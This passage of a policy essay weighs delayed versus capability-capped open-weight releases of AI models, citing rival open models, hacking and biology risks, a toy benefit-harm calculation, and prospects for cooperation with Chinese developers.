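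Releasing a weaker model's weights while keeping the strongest model hosted works less well once other developers publish stronger open-weight models. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 gave users a reason to leave OpenAI's open-weight model, and gave attackers better tools than OpenAI had been willing to provide. OpenAI still controlled GPT-5, but withholding its weights no longer limited how capable a model people could download. Hosting a model briefly before releasing its weights has an advantage here, because a developer that waits only two weeks loses few customers to a rival that releases sooner.

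### A delay or a fixed limit

A developer that releases the weights of only its "older or weaker" models might follow either of two rules. It might publish each model a year after launch, whatever the model can do, or it might refuse to publish any model above a certain level of danger. At present the two rules would often permit the same models, but they would diverge as models improved. Every dangerous ability would eventually become public under the one-year delay. If the developer instead kept a fixed limit, open-weight models would stop at that limit and fall further behind hosted models as those continued to improve.

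Delaying a release makes sense if defenders can use the time to become safe. In software, they can use a better hosted model to find many existing flaws before attackers get a similar one. But defenders will keep writing new code with new flaws, and GLM-5.3's results on Firefox suggest that the general skill of building attacks stays useful after a particular flaw is fixed. Defenders would need to keep repairing flaws faster than attackers with the older model could exploit them.

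A year is too short to build the necessary defences against pandemic weapons. A fixed limit on capability is more appropriate, and developers could raise it once vaccines and other protection are ready. The limit could apply only to dangerous biology. If developers can reliably filter that material out of the training data, they could publish models that keep improving at other things.

Capability alone doesn't determine where to put the limit, because more capable models also do more good. In the previous section's example, publishing was worth 16 and the power to recall was worth 8. Suppose each generation of models doubles the benefits and quadruples the possible harm. After one generation, both are worth 32. After two, publishing is worth 64 and the power to recall is worth 128. If benefits and harms grew at the same rate, the balance wouldn't shift. Nobody has measured either rate, and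 they probably differ between hacking, biology and ordinary work.

A fixed limit lasts only while every developer who could exceed it complies, and some are in China. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten it too. MacCarthy would press Chinese developers by requiring them to follow US safety rules if they want to sell in the American market. He argues that exempting open models from the current review gives up this leverage. Z.AI's two-week delay suggests that a Chinese developer may accept some restraint voluntarily, though the company gave up very little.

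If agreement fails and someone publishes a model above the limit, other developers gain less by withholding their own. Before they follow, they should still check how the published model compares with theirs on the particular ability that worried them. GLM-5.3's CyberGym score would have suggested that Fable 5's hacking abilities were already public, but Epoch AI's broader measure put GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best hosted models.
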